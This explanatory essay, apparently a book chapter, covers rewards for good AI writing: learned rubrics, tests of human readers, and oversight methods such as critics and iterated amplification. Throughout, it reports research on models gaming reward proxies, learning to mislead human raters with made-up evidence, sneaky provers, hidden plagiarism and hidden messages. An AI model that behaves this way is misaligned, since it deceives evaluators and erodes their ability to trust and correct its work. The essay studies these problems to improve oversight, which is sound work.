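A second rubric detects human authorship and always gives the human text 2 points more. Its gap is 2, so the optimisation ranks it above the rubric that measures quality perfectly. If the human text is better in only 42% of pairs, the perfect rubric's gap falls to −0.32, and the optimisation ranks it below a rubric that gives every text the same score.

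The method can therefore make the learner's writing worse once the learner writes better than the expert. Suppose the doctors in the medical example often write that the test is "90% accurate", which misleads novices, and the learner has stopped using the phrase. The next rubric could reward stating the test's accuracy, because this distinguishes the doctors' writing from the learner's, and training would then bring the phrase back.

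The researchers checked whether their rubrics measured quality by applying them to papers of different standards. Expert sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the paper was well written, 0.95 when it was average and 0.37 when it was poor. The gap should shrink like this if the rubrics measure quality. But even the sections from poor papers scored higher than GPT-5.6's, which is less reassuring. GPT-5.6's sections may be worse, or the rubrics may give some credit for human authorship alone.

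The choice of experts matters for the same reason. For stories, the researchers used novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners, and for Wikipedia they used articles that human editors had approved. But they selected the 13 papers used to learn the rubrics by having a language model rate 400 papers for writing quality, even though the method was intended to correct the preferences of model judges.

### Satisfying the rubric without writing better

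A learned rubric is still a proxy, and a learner can overoptimise it like any reward model. This happened in the first round of RL-XAR on academic papers. The learner's score on the first set of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the experts' 10, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Part of the fall was to be expected, because the researchers had built the second set to expose the newly trained model's faults. But the score on the third set stayed at 8.4, and rose to 9.6 only after the learner had trained on the second set as well.

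On stories, the learner's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, a change the rubric did not detect. The human authors averaged 17. The researchers then wrote a program that measured 12 surface features, including sentence length and the number of semicolons, and multiplied the rubric's reward by a score for how closely these features matched the human text. The average sentence shrank to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Sentence length was easy to correct because a program can measure it, but confusing order in an explanation would be much harder to correct.

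Motwani and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on short fiction with a fixed rubric. The reward rose steadily almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version stopped rising after a few hundred steps. Their alternative, Rubric Curriculum RL, starts with one criterion in the rubric and adds another every 100 steps.

A frozen copy of the original model acts as the judge. For each criterion, it compares every pair of stories in a group, and a story's score $W$ is the share of the other stories that it beats. When $k$ criteria are active and $k$ is at least 2, the reward is

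$$R = \frac{1}{2} W_k + \frac{1}{2(k-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{k-1} W_m$$

The newest criterion has half the weight, and the older ones share the other half. With four active criteria, a story that beats 80% of the others on the newest and 60% on each of the older three gets a reward of 0.7. The large weight helps the learner pick up the new criterion quickly, and keeping the older criteria discourages it from forgetting them. Because stories are scored against each other, they can't all approach the maximum together, as they can with a fixed rubric. The learner still has something to learn as long as some stories are better than others.

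The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On one fiction benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose its stories over the original's in 73.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric. On another writing benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3. The new method also preserved more of the variety in the original model's output. On HealthBench, it did better than training with a separate rubric for each question and improved the original model's score by 14.6%.

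However, the judge is a frozen model, so it never improves. If it cannot detect that a story is dull or that an explanation divides by the wrong total, new criteria will help only if one of them directs it to something it can detect.

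## Testing an explanation on its readers

An explanation can get a perfect rubric score and still confuse people, but a developer can check for this by testing people who have read it. After reading an explanation of the medical test, a novice should be able to interpret a positive result. A program can mark the novice's answer, but it can't verify the text on its own, because someone has to read the text first.

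### What to ask the reader

The simplest test is a comprehension question, such as "How many of the 98 people with positive results are ill?" Readers who skipped the text will fail it, but a reader can pass without understanding anything by copying the right number from the text.

Copying from the explanation helps readers less when they are given a new problem of the same kind. Suppose another disease affects 2% of people, and its test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Of 1,000 people, 16 who are ill and 98 who are healthy would test positive, so the chance of illness after a positive result is 16 out of 114, or about 14%. The writer can use readers' wrong answers to find out what the explanation failed to make clear.

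| Answer | What the reader probably did |
|---|---|
| 14% | Divided the ill people who test positive by everyone who tests positive |
| 80% | Gave the share of ill people that the test catches |
| 70% | Subtracted the false-alarm rate from that share |
| 1.6% | Divided the 16 ill people who test positive by all 1,000 |
| 9% | Repeated the answer from the explanation |

Another test is to ask the reader to predict how the thing explained will behave in a new situation. For example, the reader could be asked whether someone who tests positive on the original test would be more or less likely to be ill if 10% of people had the disease instead of 1%. A reader who understands that false alarms outnumber real cases because the disease is rare should say "more likely" without calculating anything, while one who has only memorised the steps may not know. (The chance of illness rises from 9% to 53%.)

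Some readers would have given the right answers anyway. Researchers therefore assign people at random to read an explanation $y$ or to read nothing, and compare their average scores $s$:

$$\Delta(y) = \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{read } y] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{read nothing}]$$

If 60% of novices solve the new problem after reading the explanation and 20% solve it without, the effect is 40 percentage points.

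### Percentages and counts of people

Tests of this kind are the main reason to explain the result with counts of people. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems, including the breast-screening one. None of the students knew Bayes' rule, and nobody taught it to them.

Each problem had four versions with the same answer. A version gave its figures as either probabilities or counts of people, and it was either long or short. The long versions gave the share of people who are ill, the share of ill people who test positive, and the false-alarm rate. The short versions gave only how many people test positive and how many are both ill and positive. Every student solved two versions of each problem, in sessions a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the exact value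 after rounding and the student's written working showed a valid method.

| Figures in the problem | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% correct | 28% correct |
| Counts of people | 46% correct | 50% correct |

Counts helped much more than shortening the problem did. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage say this is because counts require less arithmetic. In the breast-screening problem, a reader given counts only has to work out 8 / (8 + 95), while a reader given probabilities has to apply the whole of Bayes' rule. The most common mistake, made in 14% of all answers, was to work out how many people are ill and test positive, and stop there. A reader who answers 1.6% in the table above has made this mistake.

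A second study, with 15 students and 72 tasks each, found that talking about groups is not enough. Students gave 60 correct answers to problems with statements like "1% of women have breast cancer" and 66 to problems with statements like "the probability of breast cancer is 1%". Changing only the wording of the percentages is therefore unlikely to help a novice much.

Later experiments confirmed the advantage of counts, but success rates vary widely. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians reached the right answer 46% of the time with counts. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* lists further replications with patients, judges and managers. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* cites success rates of 72% with counts and 18% with the original wording on an easier problem, in which the test never misses a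 case.

The average is much lower. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which covered 35 studies according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, found that 24% of people solved such problems with counts and 4% with probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found that many of the people who failed with counts had translated them back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation. But most people in these experiments received only a problem. An explanation that works through the counts should do better, as Gigerenzer's lesson for gynaecologists did.

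### Feeling that one has learned

Readers can be wrong about how much they have learned from an explanation, even when they have no reason to flatter anyone. Asking them whether they found it helpful would be easier than testing them, but less reliable.

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues randomly divided Harvard physics students into two groups. In a class on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved example problems. The other group tried the same problems together before seeing the same solutions. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. After each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test.

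The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A reward model trained on these ratings would have scored the lecture higher. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students mistook the extra effort for a sign that they were learning badly.

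Fluent delivery can mislead people too. In 2013, Carpenter and colleagues showed people a video of a short lecture and found that a fluent delivery raised their estimates of how much they had learned, but not how much they actually learned. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues later found the same in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. This matters for language models because nearly everything they write is fluent, including their bad explanations.

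Ratings don't always favour the less effective teaching. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* describes a randomised trial in which medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They had all finished a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better at judging their own progress. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey of less selected students that fits the Harvard result better. In classes with little group work, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. A developer who relies on ratings would need to know which kind of reader gave them.

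### Trials of AI tutors

Several recent trials have measured what people learn from language models. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) ran a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils who got a mathematics question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a model that Google had trained for teaching. Human tutors checked each of LearnLM's messages before sending it and approved 76% with at most a tiny edit.

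| Help | Same question again | At least one later question on the topic | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with supervision | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The result depends greatly on which question pupils answer afterwards. Human tutors beat the written hints by 26 percentage points when pupils retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic could be due to chance, since its likely range is −1.4 to 12.4 points.

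*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as tutors working without supervision. Its 2,383 participants took a practice test for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. They then spent an hour working with one of 13 AI tutors, working with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test with new questions. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, and its average effect was within 1 point of that of human tutoring. Part of the gain may come from practice, because no group practised without a tutor.

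Nobody had AI help during the second test. This matters because Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that unrestricted AI help improved pupils' performance during mathematics practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it.

Expert tutors also compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems, in 2,028 pairs. Some models that the experts rated poorly still produced gains as large as a human tutor's. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped, because on the mathematical half of the test faster replies were associated with more messages from students and more correct practice. The experts could not judge reply speed from a lesson plan.

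The largest trial is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), with 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start using them immediately and which a term later. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the average class, though the plausible range is wide (0.02 to 0.51). Course ratings did not change detectably, so a university that looked only at ratings would have missed the improvement. The instructors built 33 types of tool, and the trial was too small to show which ones worked.

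*AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports a semester-long experiment with about 450 undergraduates in which an AI tutor had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. An average can hide differences between readers. The Hechinger Report describes a trial by Chung and colleagues in which all students had the same AI tutor for Python programming, but only some got practice problems in a personalised order. Beginners gained more from the personalised order than experienced students, who did just as well with a fixed one.

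### The cost of real readers

Suppose 60% of novices can solve the new problem after reading one explanation, and 50% can after reading another. A developer needs almost 400 readers for each explanation to detect this difference reliably. If the learner writes 16 explanations per request, each request needs more than 6,000 readers. Reinforcement learning can work with noisier scores, but even ten readers per explanation would mean recruiting 160 people per request.

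Learning also takes time to measure. A patient may understand the explanation today and need it again in a year, but Northcutt and colleagues measured only immediate gains, partly because the models would have been out of date before a longer study ended. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues for short randomised trials run by practitioners, which can produce evidence while a product is still changing. Such trials help a school choose a tutor but are far too slow for training a model, so researchers have tried using language models as readers.

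### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

In one early attempt, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and first trained a model only to get the answers right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to follow. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

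The game adds a reader, called the checker here because the paper's word, "verifier", would suggest a program that cannot be wrong. The writer, or prover, has two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that convince the checker, and in the sneaky role it tries to write convincing wrong ones. Each round has two stages:

1. The checker learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
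2. The prover learns by reinforcement to convince the new checker.

Let $V'$ be the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for its batch. The prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose an explanation of the medical test scores 0.8 above average. If its answer is 9%, its reward is 0.8 in the helpful role and −0.8 in the sneaky one. If its answer is 90%, the two rewards are swapped.

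Over several rounds, the helpful prover got more answers right, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

A checker trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the checker was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The method also needs a program that has the right answers, so it can make an answer of 9% easier to check but cannot establish that 9% is right.

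### A teacher rewarded for its student's progress

Checking a solution is different from learning from it. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a model at the Japanese company Sakana AI to write explanations that help another model learn. The teacher receives a question $q$ together with its solution $s$, and only has to write an explanation $t$ that connects them. A student model then reads the question and the explanation, and the reward depends on how likely it finds the solution:

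$$r^{\text{SS}} = \operatorname{avg}\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\} + \alpha \min\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\}$$

Here $\pi_s$ gives the student's probabilities for the tokens of the solution, and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. The average covers the whole solution, and the minimum adds weight to the token with the lowest probability.

A teacher could score well on this measure by opening with "the answer is 9%". A second term therefore penalises steps that make sense only to someone who already knows the solution:

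$$r^{\text{KL}} = \operatorname{avg}\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_s)\} + \alpha \max\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_s)\}$$

The penalty $r^{\text{KL}}$ compares the teacher's and student's predictions for each token of the explanation, when only the teacher $\pi_\theta$ has been given the solution. The full reward is $r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda r^{\text{KL}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

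For example, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.9 to "9%" as the first figure in the explanation, while the student assigns it 0.01. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence at that point is 3.8. If the explanation first counts the 98 positive results, the student might assign "9%" a probability of 0.8, and the divergence falls to 0.04. The teacher therefore does better by leading up to the answer. The adaptive robot teachers that Messikommer and colleagues trained received a similar penalty for acting in ways their students could not reproduce.

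The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter teacher by fine-tuning new students on its explanations and giving them problems in competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They compared these students with others trained on edited explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost 100 times larger than the teacher. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks.

| Student's size | Explanations | Before training | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 | Taught by the small teacher |
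|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1,000 | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 17,000 | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion | 1,000 | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion | 17,000 | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The small teacher did better every time, although the differences with 17,000 explanations were small and one of the benchmarks has only 30 problems. To check the reward itself, the researchers had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem before reinforcement learning, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The correlation between the rank and the student's later performance was above 0.89, so the reward is a good proxy for learning in model students.

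### Model readers and human novices

A human novice may need a different kind of explanation than a student model does. Cetin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's low-scoring explanations often relied on a calculator or included a joke. The student model had no calculator and jokes didn't help it, but a patient might welcome both. The student model also trained on at least a thousand explanations, while a patient will probably read a single explanation once.

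A model used as the reader may also lack the difficulties that the explanation should address. Counts raised the Salzburg students' success on the long problems by 30 percentage points, but a model that already knows Bayes' rule may assign 9% the same probability after counts as after percentages. The reward would then give the writer no reason to use counts. Kirchner and colleagues offer some contrary evidence, since solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people to check. But their readers only had to spot errors, and nobody tested whether they could solve a new problem afterwards.

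### Recipes that pass the test

A learner rewarded for its readers' scores will favour anything that raises them, including recipes that teach no understanding. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe a shortcut for rare diseases with a sensitive test: divide the share of people who are ill by the false-alarm rate. In the original example this gives 1% / 9%, or 11%, which is close to the right answer, but if 10% of people are ill, it gives 111%. An explanation that taught only the shortcut would score well on a test with only rare diseases and generous marking.

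Deslauriers and colleagues guarded against teaching to the test by having someone write the questions from a list of learning objectives, without seeing the course materials. The instructors never saw the questions. Northcutt and colleagues likewise hid the second test from the AI tutors. Reinforcement learning weakens this protection, because a learner that receives thousands of scores can learn what raises them without seeing the questions. Developers would have to keep changing the questions and include some, like the one about a common disease, on which the obvious recipes fail.

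### Confident and wrong

Right-or-wrong marking also ignores how sure readers are of their answers. Suppose two explanations each leave 40% of novices with a wrong answer. After the first, these novices know they don't understand and ask a doctor, but after the second, they are certain that a positive result means a 90% chance of illness. The two explanations get the same score, although the second is much more dangerous.

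A developer can correct for this by asking readers how likely their answer is to be right. If a reader gives a probability $c$, and $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is $(c - o)^2$. A reader who is 95% sure of a wrong answer adds a penalty of 0.90, while one who is 30% sure adds 0.09.

The danger is greatest when the reward depends on persuasion alone. Kirchner and colleagues trained some provers only to raise the checker's score, and counted an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. Checkers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round of the game, while checkers ten times larger resisted attacks after the first. In a pilot study, which the researchers say may have been flawed, people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, because its mistakes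 became fewer and subtler.

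## Work whose faults the human cannot see

Testing readers on an explanation can miss a fault that the test's writer doesn't know about. Novices might learn from the explanation exactly how to interpret a positive result for a disease, and still reach the wrong answer because the explanation overstates how common the disease is by a factor of ten. If nobody involved in training knows how common the disease is, nothing they do will penalise the error.

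### The evaluator's limit

A rater who doesn't know how common a disease is will respond the same way to an explanation that says it affects 1 in 100 people and to an otherwise identical one that says 1 in 1,000. Training on these responses cannot favour the correct explanation, because the rater would give the same responses whichever figure was true. The learner would therefore end up with the same policy in either case, and no single policy can favour the correct figure in both.

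The formula for the best policy under human comparisons gives the same result. For two outputs with equal scores,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\, e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}$$

If the starting model wrote the wrong figure three times as often as the right one, so does the trained model. Training may even increase this ratio. If the wrong figure makes the explanation more striking and earns an extra 0.2 points, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 training multiplies the ratio by $e^2$, or about 7.

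The argument rests on the assumption that the learner gets information only from the rater's responses. But a language model has usually been trained on medical texts before anyone rates its explanations, and those texts would differ between the two worlds. The model may therefore have already learned the right figure. Ratings on common diseases, whose figures raters can look up, may then train it to give the figure with the best evidence behind it, and it may do the same for rare diseases. The ratings can't guarantee this, because they fit equally well with a model that gives whatever figure the rater will accept, and only someone who could check the figures for rare diseases could tell which behavior the model had learned.

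The limit also applies only when the responses are exactly the same. If raters notice a fault with probability $p$, and the fault earns $g$ extra points when they miss it and costs $L$ points when they don't, it stops paying once

$$L > \frac{1-p}{p}\, g$$

If raters notice a fault once in 1,000 times and it otherwise earns 1 point, the penalty must exceed 999 points to make the fault's average reward negative. Training could in principle use such a penalty, but the learner would commit the fault an average of 1,000 times for each penalty it received.

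Training on imperfect evaluations also changes which faults remain. Suppose a learner's explanations contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes the errors in these proportions, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones are left. The explanations contain far fewer errors, but the raters would catch only 35% of those that remain, compared with 74% at the start. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts this concentration of hard-to-catch mistakes in AI-written research. It adds that the mistakes may not resemble human ones, so experience with colleagues may not help reviewers much in finding them. The paper's two leading candidates for a solution are generalisation from cases that people can check and scalable oversight, which means methods that help people evaluate work they could not evaluate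 alone.

### Plagiarism and hidden messages

A learner that has to write an original story could copy several paragraphs from an obscure magazine. It needs to remember only one story to do this, but to catch it, an evaluator has to know that story or search everything the learner might have read. The evaluator could find the source in a log of the documents the learner opened, but only if the learner looked the story up rather than memorising it during training.

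Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an evaluator can face it even when it is more capable than the learner, because while producing the work the learner may have had thoughts that never occur to the evaluator. The evaluator can make mistakes in its scores as long as the learner cannot predict them. The learner cannot exploit a judge who is too harsh or too generous at random, but it can exploit one who never recognises material from magazines.

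Two of the page's examples show how differently such cases can turn out. In one, the learner solves a large Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in only part of its answer. The evaluator can solve the puzzle too, but its solutions mostly differ from the learner's, so they don't show whether the partial answer can be completed. In the other, the learner has to produce a picture of a cat with no message hidden in the pixels. An evaluator that can't detect such messages has to give every cat picture the same score.

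A commenter on the page points out that the Sudoku solver can easily justify its answer by showing the rest of the solution. The maker of the cat picture has no comparably short proof that it contains no hidden message, although a message is easy to demonstrate once someone has found it. Plagiarism is like the cat picture, since anyone can prove copying by producing the source, but a writer has nothing similar to show that a story is original. The wrong figure in the medical explanation is more like the Sudoku, because the learner can cite a study and the evaluator can look it up.

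### An experiment on misled raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They needed tasks with known answers so they could compare what people believed with what was true. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

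The researchers trained two small models by reinforcement learning. For reading, they used a reward model trained either on people's judgements of such arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

People then evaluated answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code.

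| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first reading condition, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than random guessing. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators had not become careless.

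The untrained reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by arguing first for one choice and then for the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of those tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58%, and its error was easy to find.

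Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage. The learner received only the first 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

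Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with general preferences, but used a newer model, let it reason first, and gave both the learner and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only one of the three conditions and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only whether these results show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

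In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers have to shorten long texts. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents.

The dispute makes the experiment a better illustration of the evaluator's limit but a worse measure of ordinary practice. A reward model without access to the passage cannot favour true answers over false ones, so it can reward only how convincing they sound. In the corrected version, accuracy rose greatly because the learner could find the answer and the evaluator could check it. But the human evaluators in the original experiment had the passage, and the persuasive arguments still misled them.

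*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, in a simulated marketplace, training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. The training also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which is the use of true statements to give a false impression. It would be paltering, for example, to praise a test for finding 90% of cases without mentioning its false alarms.

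### Critiques that point out faults

One remedy is to train a second model to write criticisms of the learner's work and show them to the evaluator. A fault that might take an hour to find may take only a minute to confirm once someone has pointed it out. A novice who reads the confusing explanation of the medical test might not know why it is confusing, but can immediately check the criticism that the text divides by 98 without explaining where 98 comes from.

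Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested the idea on summaries that answered a question about a text. They fine-tuned a model on human-written critiques. Raters then listed all the faults they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques to choose from. They found about 50% more faults when they had the critiques. The critiques also raised the share of the model's summaries in which raters found a fault from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

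These results could mean that the raters were accepting bad criticisms. To check, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden fault and to record what it was. Raters found the hidden fault 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques, so they missed more than half of the faults even with help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the help hardly lowered the quality of the criticisms.

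Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). People who can't see the faults in code can't easily tell which critique is right, so the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The same programmers then rated several critiques, knowing what a good one should mention. The rest of the training followed the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

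CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters lowered the rating as much for only 6% of the answers. This comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. But the comparison shows that raters had been giving high ratings to answers with faults that they could recognise with help.

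The main weakness of critics is that they also report faults that don't exist. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. They could adjust this balance by generating 28 partial and complete critiques, adding a bonus to each one's reward model score for every passage it criticised, and choosing the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus led to longer critiques. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, because people often deleted its comments. For the medical explanation, a false complaint could do harm if it persuaded a novice that the correct answer of 9% was a mistake.

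A critic may also fail to mention faults that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong. The models seemed to recognise some bad answers without being able to say why, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. Their models were much weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. A developer could train on the model's unexplained verdicts, but people would then have to trust judgements they couldn't check.

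Both experiments showed that people find more faults with help, but neither trained a learner on the improved judgements to see whether its work got better. McAleese and colleagues mention that such training could fail if a critic removes some human biases but introduces a consistent bias of its own, which the learner could then exploit.

### Asking for a reason with each step

Another remedy, which Christiano suggests in *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, is for the learner to give a reason for each step. For the medical explanation, the learner might note that the figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from a particular national registry. An evaluator who couldn't otherwise judge the figure could then check it there.

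The reasons can take forms other than prose. A program learning the board game Go could choose a move and also predict which groups of stones a human expert would expect to survive. Christiano also suggests training one system to justify steps and another to criticise them. A person could take either role while an AI system takes the other, and the discriminator would learn to tell people from machines in both roles.

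This works well for problems like the Sudoku, where a good answer has a short justification. In the game that Kirchner and colleagues used to make solutions easier to check, people became better at judging mathematics, although the training relied on a program that had the right answers. The method works less well when an honest explanation would lower the learner's score. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders identifies this problem with a scheme in which the learner tries to maximise the evaluator's score plus a bonus for an informative explanation.

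The plagiarised story shows how the incentives can go wrong. Here are some made-up scores, with a bonus of 3 points for a full and honest explanation:

| What the learner does | Score for the story | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a story and hides the source | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Copies a story and names the source | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Writes its own story and explains how | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The learner scores highest by copying and saying nothing about it. A bonus of 5 would make writing its own story the best choice, at 9 points, but a developer can't calculate the right bonus without knowing how many points undetected copying earns. A large bonus may also lead the learner to choose actions because there is a lot to say about them, as the comment on Arbital warns.

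The reasons a learner gives can also be false. In the reading task Wen and colleagues studied, the model had to argue for every answer, and training made its arguments for wrong answers more persuasive. A reason therefore helps mainly when the evaluator can check it, for example by confirming that a cited source exists and says what the learner claims.

### Demonstrators with AI assistants

Critiques and reasons help a person judge the learner's work. Christiano's third remedy also helps the person do the work. Imitation normally limits the learner to what the demonstrator can do, so he proposes giving the demonstrator a team of AI assistants and training the learner to imitate the whole team. The assistants are copies of the learner from an earlier stage. Once the learner can do alone what the person and the assistants did together, it becomes the new assistant, and the process repeats.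 Christiano later developed this idea under the name iterated amplification. If $H$ is the person and $A_n$ is the learner after round $n$,

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Train}\big(H \text{ with } k \text{ copies of } A_n\big)$$

The report on whether to screen a whole population for a disease is a suitable task. Suppose that it rests on 300 studies, that the current learner can write a reliable page on up to 15 of them, and that the doctor has 20 copies of this learner. One round could go as follows:

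1. The doctor divides the question into 20 parts. One part asks how common the disease is at each age, another how often the test gives a false alarm, and another what harm the follow-up examinations do.
2. Each assistant reads the studies on its part, at most 15 of them, and writes a page.
3. The doctor reads the 20 pages and notices a conflict. One page says that 9% of healthy people get a false alarm, and another says 61%. The doctor asks both assistants what they counted. The first counted a single test, and the second counted ten yearly tests, over which the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.91^{10}$, or 61%, if the results are independent.
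4. The doctor decides that readers need both numbers, asks an assistant to explain the difference in a paragraph, and writes the report from the corrected pages.
5. After many such reports on different diseases, the developers train the learner to produce the whole report from the question and the studies. They also train it on the smaller tasks, such as dividing a question and comparing two pages.

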